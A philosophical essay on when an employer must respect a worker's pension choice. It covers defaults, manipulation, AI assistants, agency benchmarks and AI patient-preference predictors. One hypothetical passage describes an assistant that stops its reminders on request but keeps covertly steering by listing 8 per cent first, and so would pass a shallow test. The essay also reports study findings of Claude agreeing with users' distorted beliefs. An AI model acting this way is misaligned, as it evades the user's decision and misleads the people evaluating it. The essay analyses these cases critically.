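Sunstein and Thaler think this kind of evidence also undermines arguments from autonomy, because people's choices are sometimes a product of the setting. That would be right if autonomy meant choosing independently of one's surroundings, but most of the grounds for respecting choices don't require this. Ruth's wages are hers whichever form she received, so on Ripstein's reading of Kant, an employer who takes another £125 a month is using what belongs to her for a purpose she did not set. On Darwall's view, she can tell the employer to stop without having to show that 3 per cent is wise. For Sugden, what matters is that she can no longer spend the £125 as she likes.

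Mill's reason for respecting Ruth's choice is more vulnerable. If the order of the list determined what she chose, she exercised little judgement, and the choice has little value as practice. Only his general rule against interference would then protect it. Neutrality protects her even less. A neutral government could not override her choice on the ground that thrifty people live better lives, but it might do so on the ground that nearly everyone wants enough to live on in old age.

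Even Sunstein and Thaler would leave Ruth on 3 per cent if she insisted. They say it would be "fanatical" to let freedom of choice override every other consideration, but their proposals always let people opt out, and they think this respects autonomy enough.

The employer can also act on what it knows without overriding anyone, by telling Ruth about the effect of the form and asking her again, as long as it does the same for people who chose 8 per cent. Suppose 100 employees chose each rate, and a quarter of people change their answer when asked again, as in the experiments Sugden cites. If the employer asks only those who chose 3 per cent, 75 people will end up on 3 per cent and 125 on 8, although nobody has learned anything. Asking Ruth repeatedly until she said 8 would also override her choice.

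### Nobody has chosen yet

Suppose Ruth has not yet seen a form, and her employer has to decide what will happen if she never returns one. She has not made a choice that her employer could respect. Failing to return the form would not be a choice either, since she might have lost it.

Sunstein and Thaler argue that the employer cannot avoid steering her:

1. It must have some rule for people who don't reply.
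2. Any rule will affect how much those people save.
3. So the employer will influence their saving whatever it does.
4. It should therefore pick the rule that makes them better off.

No law of nature sets savings contributions at zero when an employee says nothing. The employer could set the default to whatever most employees would choose, but if those choices depend on how the form is written, there is no independent majority choice to follow. It could instead require everyone to choose, but many people would rather not, and the requirement would also affect saving. In one study, requiring a choice led more people to enrol than an opt-in plan did, but fewer than automatic enrolment did.

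Sometimes it's obvious which default to set. When American tax law changed so that staff could pay for parking out of untaxed income, Sunstein and Thaler's university made this the default. Everyone stood to save money, but Sunstein and Thaler suspect that many professors, including themselves, would have lost the form if they had needed to return one to enroll. A default pension contribution rate is harder to choose, because more money in Ruth's pension means less for her rent.

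The first three steps of the argument are sound wherever people respond to defaults, but the fourth doesn't follow. Ivanković and Moles cite Till Grüne-Yanoff's reply that a government might decide it should not try to improve people's welfare through design. Ruth's employer could choose 3 per cent because its software already uses that figure, or 8 per cent because it promised the union. It would still influence how much she saves, but without aiming to benefit her.

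Part of this dispute is about what "paternalism" means. Sunstein and Thaler call a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off. If paternalism instead requires taking over a decision that belongs to someone else, a default that Ruth can change by ticking one box hardly counts, even if her employer chose it for her benefit.

There is also disagreement about whether deliberate influence is worse than accidental influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a man called Jones who is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He is bound to bump into people, and he takes advantage of this to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. The entry argues that, similarly, the fact that some influence on people's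 choices is unavoidable doesn't by itself make it legitimate to influence them on purpose.

Ivanković and Moles reply that the contrast weakens once the designer can predict the effects of every available arrangement. They imagine a cafeteria manager, Carolyn, who can do this and loses her job after customers protest. The remaining staff happen to set out the food in nearly the same way, and her successor, James, who knows as much as she did, is happy to leave it that way. The customers seem to have the same grounds for complaint, if any, under James as under Carolyn. They have a better complaint against Naïve Bill, who knows the effect of only one arrangement and tries it on them, because he could have refrained.

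This seems right, and the subway example doesn't refute it. Jones's shove is wrong mainly because of what it does to his rival. If he had used the crush to ease a dozing stranger off at her own stop, few people would mind. Ivanković and Moles say their argument is neutral about which way a designer should steer, so they can condemn Jones too. If Ruth's employer knows what each default will do, she can't fairly complain that the employer influenced her, but she can complain about the direction of that influence or the employer's reasons for it.

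The employer could try to avoid this problem by picking defaults at random. Ivanković and Moles doubt that this makes sense for a park or a doctor's explanation, but it would be easy with pensions. People with odd payroll numbers could start on 3 per cent and those with even numbers on 8 per cent. Two colleagues on the same pay might then retire with very different incomes because of their payroll numbers, and neither would have had any more say than before.

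*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* goes further than Ivanković and Moles. It argues that designers unavoidably contribute to what people choose, and that they often have a legitimate claim to decide what they contribute to. They can therefore consider the content of those choices without objectionably substituting their judgement for other people's. This argument is more convincing for a cafeteria, which owns its food, than for a pension default, which redirects part of Ruth's pay. Because the money is hers, the employer should at least tell her plainly what the default is and make it easy to opt out.

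Openness matters for another reason. Friedman suggests in *Default Rules and Soft Paternalism* that it can be rational to go along with a default. If employers usually set the option that most of their staff prefer, an employee can treat the default as evidence of what colleagues have chosen instead of spending time finding out more. But an employer that picks 8 per cent to raise saving, and lets Ruth assume that 8 is the popular choice, is taking advantage of a reasonable inference. It can avoid this by explaining why it chose the rate.

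None of the grounds determines whether the employer should set 3 or 8 per cent, but some of them affect how it should design the scheme. On Darwall's view, it must give Ruth a real chance to decide. Mill would probably want a form that made her think, which favours requiring a choice. Sugden's criterion counts against a scheme that offers only 8 per cent.

Grill is less troubled by missing options. He argues in *Expanding the Nudge* that design partly determines which preferences people form, so a subway station without vending machines doesn't necessarily frustrate anyone's preference for sweets. That may be true of sweets, which people often want only when they see them, but Ruth will want money for her rent whether or not a form mentions 3 per cent.

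People can also share control of the default. *Power to Nudge* defends government nudges against the charge that they put citizens under alien control, provided the nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. A company could similarly publish its reasons and let staff vote on the rate. This would fit Sugden's contractarian approach well, because the employees would authorise the default themselves.

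The fact that another form would have reversed Ruth's choice has almost no bearing on whether her employer may override it, but it matters a great deal to how the employer should design the form. If everyone would choose the same rate on any form, the employer could use any layout. The employer's responsibility for the result grows with the layout's influence on it.

Governments can bear much of the responsibility for people's choices when they set the default. Sunstein and Thaler compare two American states that gave drivers a choice between cheaper insurance and a fuller right to sue. In New Jersey, where the cheaper policy was the default, about 20 per cent of drivers acquired the full right. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, 75 per cent kept it. Drivers in the two states are unlikely to have held such different views about lawsuits, so the default probably affected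 many of their choices. This gave legislators a strong reason to consider carefully which default to write into law, though it is not a reason to cancel any driver's policy.

### Ruth chose 8 per cent in January and 3 in June

Suppose Ruth chooses 8 per cent in January and asks for 3 per cent in June. Her employer has two actual choices to respect, and from June it can't follow both.

The simplest rule is to follow the latest choice. This doesn't assume that Ruth is wiser in June. Her employer applied her January choice to her pay for five months. The June wages are hers too, so she can decide what happens to them.

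*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* extends Sugden's defence of markets to people like Ruth. It models an economy in which people can store goods from one period to the next but disagree with their earlier selves about how to use them. In this model, competitive markets still give such people as much opportunity as possible, by letting their successive selves make voluntary exchanges. If opportunity is what matters, this supports letting Ruth change her rate in June.

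Following someone's latest choice gives power to whoever decides when to ask. An employer that wanted low contributions could send Ruth a form every month with 3 per cent at the top, and stop once she ticked it. An employer could prevent this by asking everyone on a fixed date, or by letting people change their rate whenever they like.

In January, Ruth might also have told her employer to refuse any request for a lower rate before December. If she did, her request in June is exactly what she wanted protection from. But simply ticking 8 per cent on a form doesn't give that instruction, so the employer can't treat her first choice as a promise just because it approves of the rate.

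Even then, it is hard for Ruth to bind herself. If her employer promised her that it would refuse a reduction, she can normally release it from that promise, because people can usually waive promises made to them. She seems to do so when she asks for 3 per cent in June. To make the commitment binding, she would have to give someone else a say, for example by agreeing that her sister must also sign any reduction. Pension schemes already bind people to some extent, since savers usually can't withdraw their money before a certain age.

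How much such a commitment is worth depends on the ground for respecting choices. Kant doesn't object to contracts that limit what a person may do later, and Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery doesn't apply to an 11-month savings plan. Sugden's formal theory gives the commitment no value, though he allows for exceptions. Lecouteux (2021), in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, explains that for a contractarian the only troubling cases are those in which people themselves acknowledge that their self-control has failed. This suggests that Ruth's employer may hold her to 8 per cent if she asks, but may not diagnose weakness of will and do it unasked.

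A less binding commitment may often be enough. Sunstein and Thaler describe a plan in which employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises, and can leave at any time. Many joined, few left, and saving rose significantly. The plan let people's earlier decisions shape their later saving while leaving them free to change their minds.

A payroll clerk who remembers Ruth's January choice might, out of kindness, want to keep her on 8 per cent by pretending to have lost her June form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Tonya has made an autonomous decision to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her when she is tempted to go back. According to the entry, Irving plausibly does right on balance, but it would have been morally better to help her without manipulation. Much less is at stake in Ruth's case, so the clerk does not have that excuse.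 If Ruth had asked him in January to lose the form, her complaint would be much weaker.

Another suggestion is to follow the choice Ruth will eventually endorse. At 70 she may well wish she had saved more. But Oliver points out that older people may have forgotten what they wanted when they were young, just as young people may fail to imagine what they will want later. At 70 Ruth would enjoy the extra pension without having to find this month's rent. Her regret would be a good reason to warn younger colleagues, but it wouldn't show that the June choice was wrong.

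What people later endorse also depends on what happened to them in the meantime. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, Richard Pettigrew imagines Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have another, that consent is fully effective. He does not say that this later consent excuses the pressure to have the first child. Similarly, if Ruth's employer forced her to save 8 per cent and she came to like watching the balance grow, her later choice of 8 per cent would count in full, but she could still complain about the years when she had asked to save 3.

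The employer should therefore follow Ruth's latest choice, unless she deliberately set up an arrangement to limit it. The employer can't rely on her future approval instead, because in June nobody knows what it will be.

### A seller designed the form to produce 3 per cent

Suppose the company that supplies the pension form also sells holidays to the same employees. They buy more holidays when less of their pay goes into pensions, so the company tests several forms and supplies the one on which most people choose 3 per cent. Ruth fills it in and chooses 3 per cent. Her employer doesn't know about the tests.

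Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether the seller has manipulated Ruth depends on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry sorts most theories into three groups. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason, for example through hidden influence, and a list ordered to exploit a bias that Ruth hasn't noticed fits this well. In the second, manipulation is trickery that leads people into a mistake. The seller would clearly have tricked Ruth if it had marked 3 per cent as "recommended" when nobody had recommended it, but if she was undecided and the order merely settled her choice, it's harder to say what her mistake was. The third group emphasises pressure, such as nagging or guilt, and a simple list applies none.

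Ruth's state of mind could have been exactly the same if a printer had put 3 per cent first by accident. So if the seller's involvement makes a difference, it must be because of what the seller did to her, since her preference is no less stable when the seller is involved.

Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses a person's ability to act for reasons to serve the manipulator's ends. Sarah Buss denies that autonomy is the main issue, because a manipulated person still makes her own choice. According to Sophie Gibert, manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, so to show that the form wronged Ruth, we would have to find a right of hers that it violated. Cass Sunstein (2025) proposes giving people a legal right against manipulation, with a definition just precise enough for regulators to use.

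All four can say that the seller acted wrongly without saying that Ruth's choice has become worthless, though Gibert would first need to identify a right that the seller violated. Many medical ethicists go further and say that manipulation makes consent invalid. But calling consent invalid doesn't settle who may no longer rely on it. The seller can't answer Ruth's complaint by pointing out that she ticked the box, since it designed the form to get her to tick it. That doesn't mean her employer, or anyone else, may now choose 8 per cent on her behalf.

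Work on coercion supports treating the seller and the employer differently. In *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, Kiener argues that when a third party coerces someone into consenting, whether the consent is valid depends on the behaviour of the person who receives it, not on the coercion alone. Manipulation is usually milder than coercion, so an employer who doesn't know about the seller's tests should be at least as entitled to act on Ruth's form as it would be if she had been coerced. Once it finds out about the tests, it can't keep using the form as if nothing had happened.

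Consent may also lose only part of its force. Dougherty argues that some consent makes an action less seriously wrong without making it permissible. Pettigrew similarly thinks that consent can be less than fully effective when it rests on preferences formed under unjust social pressure, depending on how much room the person had to exercise agency. His examples involve a whole upbringing, which is a far stronger influence than a pension form, but the idea still helps to distinguish one form from another. Ruth has plenty of room to decide if the form shows both rates clearly and merely lists 3 per cent first, but she has less if she must telephone an office to get 8 per cent.

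Sugden would object to the second form more than the first. According to Oliver, the standard of fair dealing that Sugden developed with Bruce Lyons forbids sellers to deceive customers or obstruct their dealings with others, but it allows the psychological cues that Oliver would sometimes regulate. In Oliver's example, a shopkeeper notices that people buy more discounted biscuits when the same biscuits sit beside them at full price, so she arranges her shelves that way. Oliver thinks she has deliberately altered her customers' choices for her own benefit, though he doesn't think they have made an obvious error.

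Oliver's approach suits pensions better than Sugden's does. Ruth may fill in the form once and not look at it again for years, so she has little chance to learn from experience, and a rival seller can't easily offer her a better form. A regulator could reasonably forbid suppliers to test pension forms to increase their other sales, and could do so without deciding how much anyone should save.

When Ruth's employer learns about the tests, it should tell all its staff about them, whichever rate they chose, and ask them to choose again on a form that someone else has designed. The new form will have to list one of the rates first, and Ruth may still be undecided. But if she hears all the facts and says she would rather have the holiday, her employer should deduct 3 per cent.

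## Who owes respect when a person deals with an AI assistant

Suppose Ruth's employer replaces its pension form with an AI assistant, a program built on a large language model. The assistant answers questions and records each employee's choice. Ruth chooses to contribute 3 per cent. The assistant records this and explains why 8 per cent would be better. When she gets the same advice the next day, she types, "Stop. This is my decision." The reply reads, "You're right, and I'm sorry," and the advice stops.

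If Ruth's parents had nagged her and then apologised, she could assume that they now accepted her authority over her own pay. It is less clear what she can assume about the assistant, or whether that matters as long as the advice has stopped.

### Which grounds need someone who can recognise authority

Darwall's ground for respect depends on what the assistant is capable of, because a demand must be addressed to someone who can accept it as legitimate and answer for ignoring it. If the assistant can do neither, it may still stop every time Ruth types "Stop", as an alarm clock does when she switches it off, but it doesn't owe it to her to stop.

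Mill's and Sugden's reasons for respecting Ruth's choices apply whatever the assistant can or cannot recognise. Mill's applies because Ruth gets no practice in making plans if she lets an assistant make them all. Sugden's applies because an assistant that mentions only two of the scheme's five contribution rates can effectively leave her with less opportunity.

Kantian independence is harder to apply to an AI assistant. It means independence from other people's choices, so a landslide that buries the shopper's money makes him poorer without violating it. A program isn't a person either, but somebody chose to run it. If Ruth's employer designed the assistant to raise low contributions without asking, the employer has used her wages for a purpose she did not set. If the assistant raised her contribution because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen, the employer should return the money,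 but it has not tried to decide for her how her wages are used.

### The argument that deferring to chatbots is undignified

Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, build on Darwall's idea of dignity and ask how people should treat chatbots. In outline, they argue:

1. A person's dignity includes the authority to make demands of others, who have the same authority in return.
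2. Showing someone this kind of respect makes sense only if they can recognise your authority too.
3. Current chatbots can't, because they lack the necessary moral and rational capacities.
4. People nevertheless tend to treat chatbots as if they were people, and companies seem to design them to encourage this.
5. Someone who treats a chatbot as a partner in mutual respect therefore fails to respect their own dignity.

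Van der Rijt and his co-authors discuss Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula is said to have planned to make consul. They argue that having to defer to a horse as they would to a consul would degrade senators, even if the horse were trained to nod back. They apply the argument to four uses of chatbots: finding information, customer service, advice and companionship.

The second step is plausible, but the conclusion is narrower than it seems. Someone who thanks a chatbot may be acting out of habit, like someone who apologises to a chair after bumping into it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also holds that language models have no real respect for the people they talk to, and that nobody owes the models conversational respect in return. But it doesn't follow that being polite to them is degrading, since we lose nothing by apologising to a chair even though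 we don't owe it an apology.

New Polity's *In Defense of AI Chatbots* makes a related point against a different critic, Barnes. Some people strongly tend to see chatbots as persons and others have little or no such tendency, so an objection based on it applies only to the first group. Van der Rijt and his colleagues could answer that a senator who bows ironically has still bowed. That answer works for a public ceremony, but typing "please" alone at a desk has no such public meaning.

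The argument is most convincing when people have no choice. Suppose an airline's chatbot won't process a refund until the customer has explained why she deserves one. She has to justify herself to something that cannot be accountable to her, and she can't avoid this by keeping an ironic distance. But it seems harsh to say that she has failed to respect herself, when the airline put her in that position. (Kantians also disagree about whether using language models breaches a duty to oneself for another reason. Aylsworth and Castro (2026), in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, defend the view that it can, because people have a duty to cultivate their own capacities.)

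### Could an AI system answer for what it does?

The third step in the dignity argument concerns current chatbots, and later systems might be different. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could in principle have both of Rawls's moral powers, even if it felt nothing. They don't think today's systems have these powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless developers set out to build them in.

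Rawls's requirement that citizens act *from* principles of justice, and not merely in accordance with them, is the difficult part because it seems to call for the right inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls wanted to exclude people who comply only while it suits them, so what matters is whether someone would still comply when it stopped being convenient. Researchers could test an AI system for this by placing it in the majority in a simulated vote, then in the minority, and checking whether it applied the same principles both times. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also point out that Kant thought people could never be certain of their own motives, so it would be unfair to require proof from a machine.

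This is a good reply about motives, but Darwall's theory also requires accountability. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot bear moral responsibility because they make no commitments that they treat as their own. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's outputs, including its written reasoning, and that the randomness in how it selects words does not make the selection a choice.

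His argument depends on a disputed theory of meaning. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an opposing camp, which holds that a sufficiently complex system could be a moral agent if organised in the right way. Someone in that camp will deny that models are like thermometers.

A more practical argument avoids this dispute. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) observes that owners can upgrade a digital system, instruct it to change its characteristics, or quickly delete the memories that would make it averse to something. If Ruth blames the assistant for nagging her and her employer installs a different model overnight, nothing is left to bear the blame, even if the old model understood her perfectly.

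We might instead count AI systems as persons for certain purposes, as the law does with companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a status that communities confer, with a bundle of rights and responsibilities. This could give Ruth grounds for a complaint and somewhere to send it. But having this status wouldn't enable the assistant to recognise Ruth's status, and any compensation would have to come from money that people had set aside.

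### The developer and the deployer

For now, Ruth has to direct her demand to a person. Keshet says responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions involved. In Ruth's case, the developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is her employer, which chose the model and told it to encourage saving. She can demand that her employer stop the reminders, since it ordered them. If the model would have kept sending them regardless of the employer's instructions, she also has a complaint against the developer.

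When Ruth types "Stop", nobody at either company is reading, so neither can accept her demand at that moment as her parents could. The companies have to prepare for it by making sure that the assistant stops when an employee tells it to and that she can reach a person if it doesn't. The paper on bureaucracies concludes that public bodies should place AI systems within complete networks of human moral agency. A private employer has a similar reason to do so. Without such a network, Ruth may have nobody to complain to even if everyone involved has behaved reasonably.

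This arrangement gives her less than she would get under Darwall's theory, because the people who owe her respect may never learn that she exists. But the officials who design tax forms may never learn that a particular taxpayer exists either, and taxpayers can still hold them to account.

### Whether neutrality applies to AI companies

More than one billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). Some companies' assistants talk to a great many people, so a developer that admires thrift could encourage it on a scale few governments could match.

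The main argument for state neutrality doesn't transfer easily to an AI company, because it rests on the state's use of force, and the company can't force anyone to be thrifty. Patten's argument from fairness comes closer to applying, since it exempts private sellers partly because their customers can go elsewhere. If only a few companies offer capable assistants, and all of them favour the same way of living, going elsewhere won't help.

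The case is clearest when the state deploys the assistant. If a council replaces its benefits office with an assistant, residents have to use it, and the council still has a duty of neutrality even if it buys the software from someone else. Ruth's position is similar in one respect, since she can't pick a different assistant without changing jobs.

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to support human flourishing, which sounds like perfectionism. But they accept that this could turn into paternalism, and they distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that others define or enforce on their behalf. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single point of moral control. This is close to Patten's neutrality of treatment, in which the council opens its field to every sport. Neutrality of treatment seems a reasonable standard for a large AI company,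 even if it has no strict duty to be neutral. Under that standard, an assistant could coach someone in thrift at her request but could not press thrift on everyone by default.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the constitution "the final authority" on how the company wants its model Claude to be and to behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), users have a right to make decisions about their own lives, and if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a test that refers to "paternalistic or preachy" assistants, so the company also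 regards excessive caution as a fault.

The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests, but to respect the user's final decision. It also told them never to steer users to further the model's own agenda.

Both documents let an assistant reason with users and try to persuade them, as Mill allowed, and both normally leave the final decision to the user. Anthropic's instruction to weigh autonomy against welfare would trouble Groll, who thinks a competent person's will should settle the matter. But the instruction concerns requests for help, and even Kant lets a helper refuse for the other person's good. Weighing Ruth's autonomy against her welfare is harder to justify when she only wants the assistant to leave her alone.

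A ban on steering does little for people whose preferences depend on context. Ruth will choose whichever rate the assistant mentions first, and it has to mention one of them first, so it can settle her choice without trying to steer her. A rule that addressed this would have to cover how a model presents options to an undecided user. For example, it could require the model to explain how each rate would affect this month's pay and her pension before asking her to choose.

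Ruth also can't easily treat these documents as promises to her. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, observes that many rules for digital services increasingly focus on users, whereas Anthropic's constitution is addressed primarily to Claude. Publishing it still helps her, because she can tell whether a model behaves as the company intended and, if it doesn't, complain that the company has fallen short of its own standard.

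### HumanAgencyBench

Written rules don't show how models behave. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they take to support people's agency. For each kind, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers used automatic methods to select 500 good and varied ones. A second model marked each reply out of ten by deducting points for listed faults. The average scores, as percentages, were low to moderate:

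| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | What scores well | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but omits something crucial | Asking for it | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value ahead of an ordinary benefit such as money | Helping on the user's terms | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | Pointing it out | 39.6 |
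| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | Leaving it to the user | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding without giving it away | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the model's limits | 33.0 |

The test for value manipulation comes closest to measuring respect for a choice regardless of its content. For example, a user might care enough about palindromes to give up money for them. A model scores well if it accepts this and badly if it steers the user towards the money. The results suggest that a model can leave decisions to users and still steer them away from what they value. Anthropic's models scored lowest on this test, averaging 25.1 per cent, while Meta's scored highest with 56.2. But Anthropic's scored highest on leaving important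 decisions to the user, with 59.5 per cent against 17.8 for xAI's.

The test on important decisions is harder to interpret. In early trials the models always left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. A model now scores well by refusing to decide for a user who has explained why she wants someone else to choose. If it refuses because deciding for herself would be better for her, Shiffrin would call that paternalistic. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest avoiding this problem by letting users choose whether an assistant acts as a concierge (who carries out requests), a collaborator, or a coach (who challenges users but can be overruled by them).

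People also disagree about which replies support agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The marking model's agreement with the human average was 0.58. The newest models tested were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Scores can change sharply between versions. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 per cent.

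### Disempowerment in real conversations

Evidence from real users is valuable because imaginary ones can't regret anything. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. The researchers could seldom observe anyone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which language models rated from none to severe in each conversation.

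The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). These cases usually involved Claude agreeing with a user's existing beliefs, such as a suspicion that colleagues were conspiring against him. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was less common, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

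The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that in 0.018 per cent of conversations users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell the assistant.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. A developer therefore can't assume that a model respects people just because they like its answers. The ratings may also show that some people really want to defer, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring isn't always disempowering. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why.

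This study measures what Enoch calls non-alienation, or living in line with one's deep commitments. Sharma and colleagues define values as guiding principles that hold across situations, and explicitly exclude shallow preferences. That definition suits a message that ends a marriage, but it leaves out most choices that depend on how a shelf or a form is arranged. If Ruth has no settled view about saving and picks 3 per cent because the assistant mentioned it first, she hasn't acted against her values. HumanAgencyBench would miss this case too, because its users state their odd values plainly and each message gets one reply. Neither study tests whether a person would have chosen differently if the assistant had put the options in another order.

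### Conformity and recognition

Both studies measure conformity, meaning how closely an assistant's behavior matches that of a respectful person. For Mill's and Sugden's purposes, conformity may be all Ruth needs from the assistant. If the assistant leaves her room to think and keeps her options open, its reasons for doing so don't affect either argument.

But two people can both do what they're asked in one exchange and still differ in a way that matters later. An essay published by the William Temple Foundation contrasts giving weight to someone's protest with treating it as a signal to adapt to. Ruth's parents could do either. They will stop trying to change her pension rate if they accept that it's up to her. But if they notice only that nagging annoys her, they may leave a brochure about poverty in old age on the kitchen table.

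An assistant built to raise contributions could do the same. After Ruth tells it to stop, it might drop the reminders but mention 8 per cent first the next time she asks about her pension. It would pass a test that recorded only whether the reminders stopped. A better test would follow the same user for months, while the deployer kept rewarding higher contributions, and check whether the assistant found less obvious ways to pursue them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have this kind of robustness in mind. An assistant that passed would be much safer for Ruth to use, but she would still need a person to answer for it if it failed.

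## Acting on a predicted choice

Suppose Ruth's assistant has read years of her emails and can predict which pension rate she would choose. Her employer could then skip the form and deduct the predicted amount. Even if the prediction is right, Ruth hasn't chosen anything, so her employer can't answer a complaint by saying that she agreed. Likewise, a shopkeeper who charges a regular customer for a can he hasn't ordered can't say that the customer agreed to buy it.

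The employer can easily fix this by asking Ruth, but some people can't answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

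### The Personalised Patient Preference Predictor

In such cases, doctors and relatives usually try to choose what the patient would choose if she could, a standard called substituted judgement. They often get it wrong. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives misjudged about a third of people's choices in hypothetical cases. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program that would predict a patient's choice from surveys of people with similar traits, such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that S's treatment shouldn't depend on what other women of 26 want.

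Earp and his co-authors designed the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. Developers would fine-tune (further train) a large language model on text by or about one patient. They could use her emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaire answers, or her relatives' accounts of her. Doctors could then ask the model which treatment she would want, how much say she would give her family, and how sure she would be.

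Earp and colleagues expect the P4 to be more accurate than the survey method for people with unusual views, and to cover situations that no survey asked about. They also expect its predictions to reflect the patient's own values, and think it might relieve relatives of some of the responsibility. Critics replied that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. But if S's husband remembers her saying that she would refuse tube feeding, doctors take that into account even if he never understood why. This is a fair answer, but the husband is reporting something S said, while the model may be inferring something she never said.

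### How accurate predictions are

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and his co-authors say they have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

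None of these models learned from anyone's writing, so the study doesn't show how well a P4 would work. The figure also depends on how evenly people's answers were split. If 65 per cent of a group want resuscitation, always guessing "yes" will be right 65 per cent of the time.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which language models used interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers to a long survey. The models' score of about 85 per cent was their accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a model that matched 68 per cent would score 85 per cent. The study's researchers gave the models each person's interview directly, instead of fine-tuning them on years of text as the P4's developers would.

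According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

When a patient's preferences depend on context, there may be no single choice to predict. She might accept an operation described by its survival rate and refuse the same one described by its death rate. A perfect model of her would reproduce both answers, so the person wording the question would determine her treatment. Critics of the P4 have pointed out that a language model's answers can also change with the politeness or wording of a prompt. Its developers could reduce that variation by testing prompts, but the patient's own answer would still depend on how the operation was described.

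Earp and his co-authors don't always want the P4 to predict the choice a patient would actually have made. They think that if a patient would have refused an intravenous drug because of a morbid fear of needles, the prediction should be based on her deeper values instead. This is sensible for needles, but somebody has to decide which of her reactions express her values, and Sugden's doubts about finding an inner rational agent apply to that decision too.

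### Annoni's objection

In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) argues that giving patients the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy. He imagines a doctor who gives a competent patient a placebo without telling him, reasonably assuming that the patient would want it. The patient may get the result he wants, but the doctor has still deceived him.

Huang and Cong (2025), in *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*, relate this to philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's distinction between the usefulness of deciding for yourself and the value of taking part in the decision. An accurate prediction might serve a patient's interests as well as her own decision would, but it can't give her a part in deciding.

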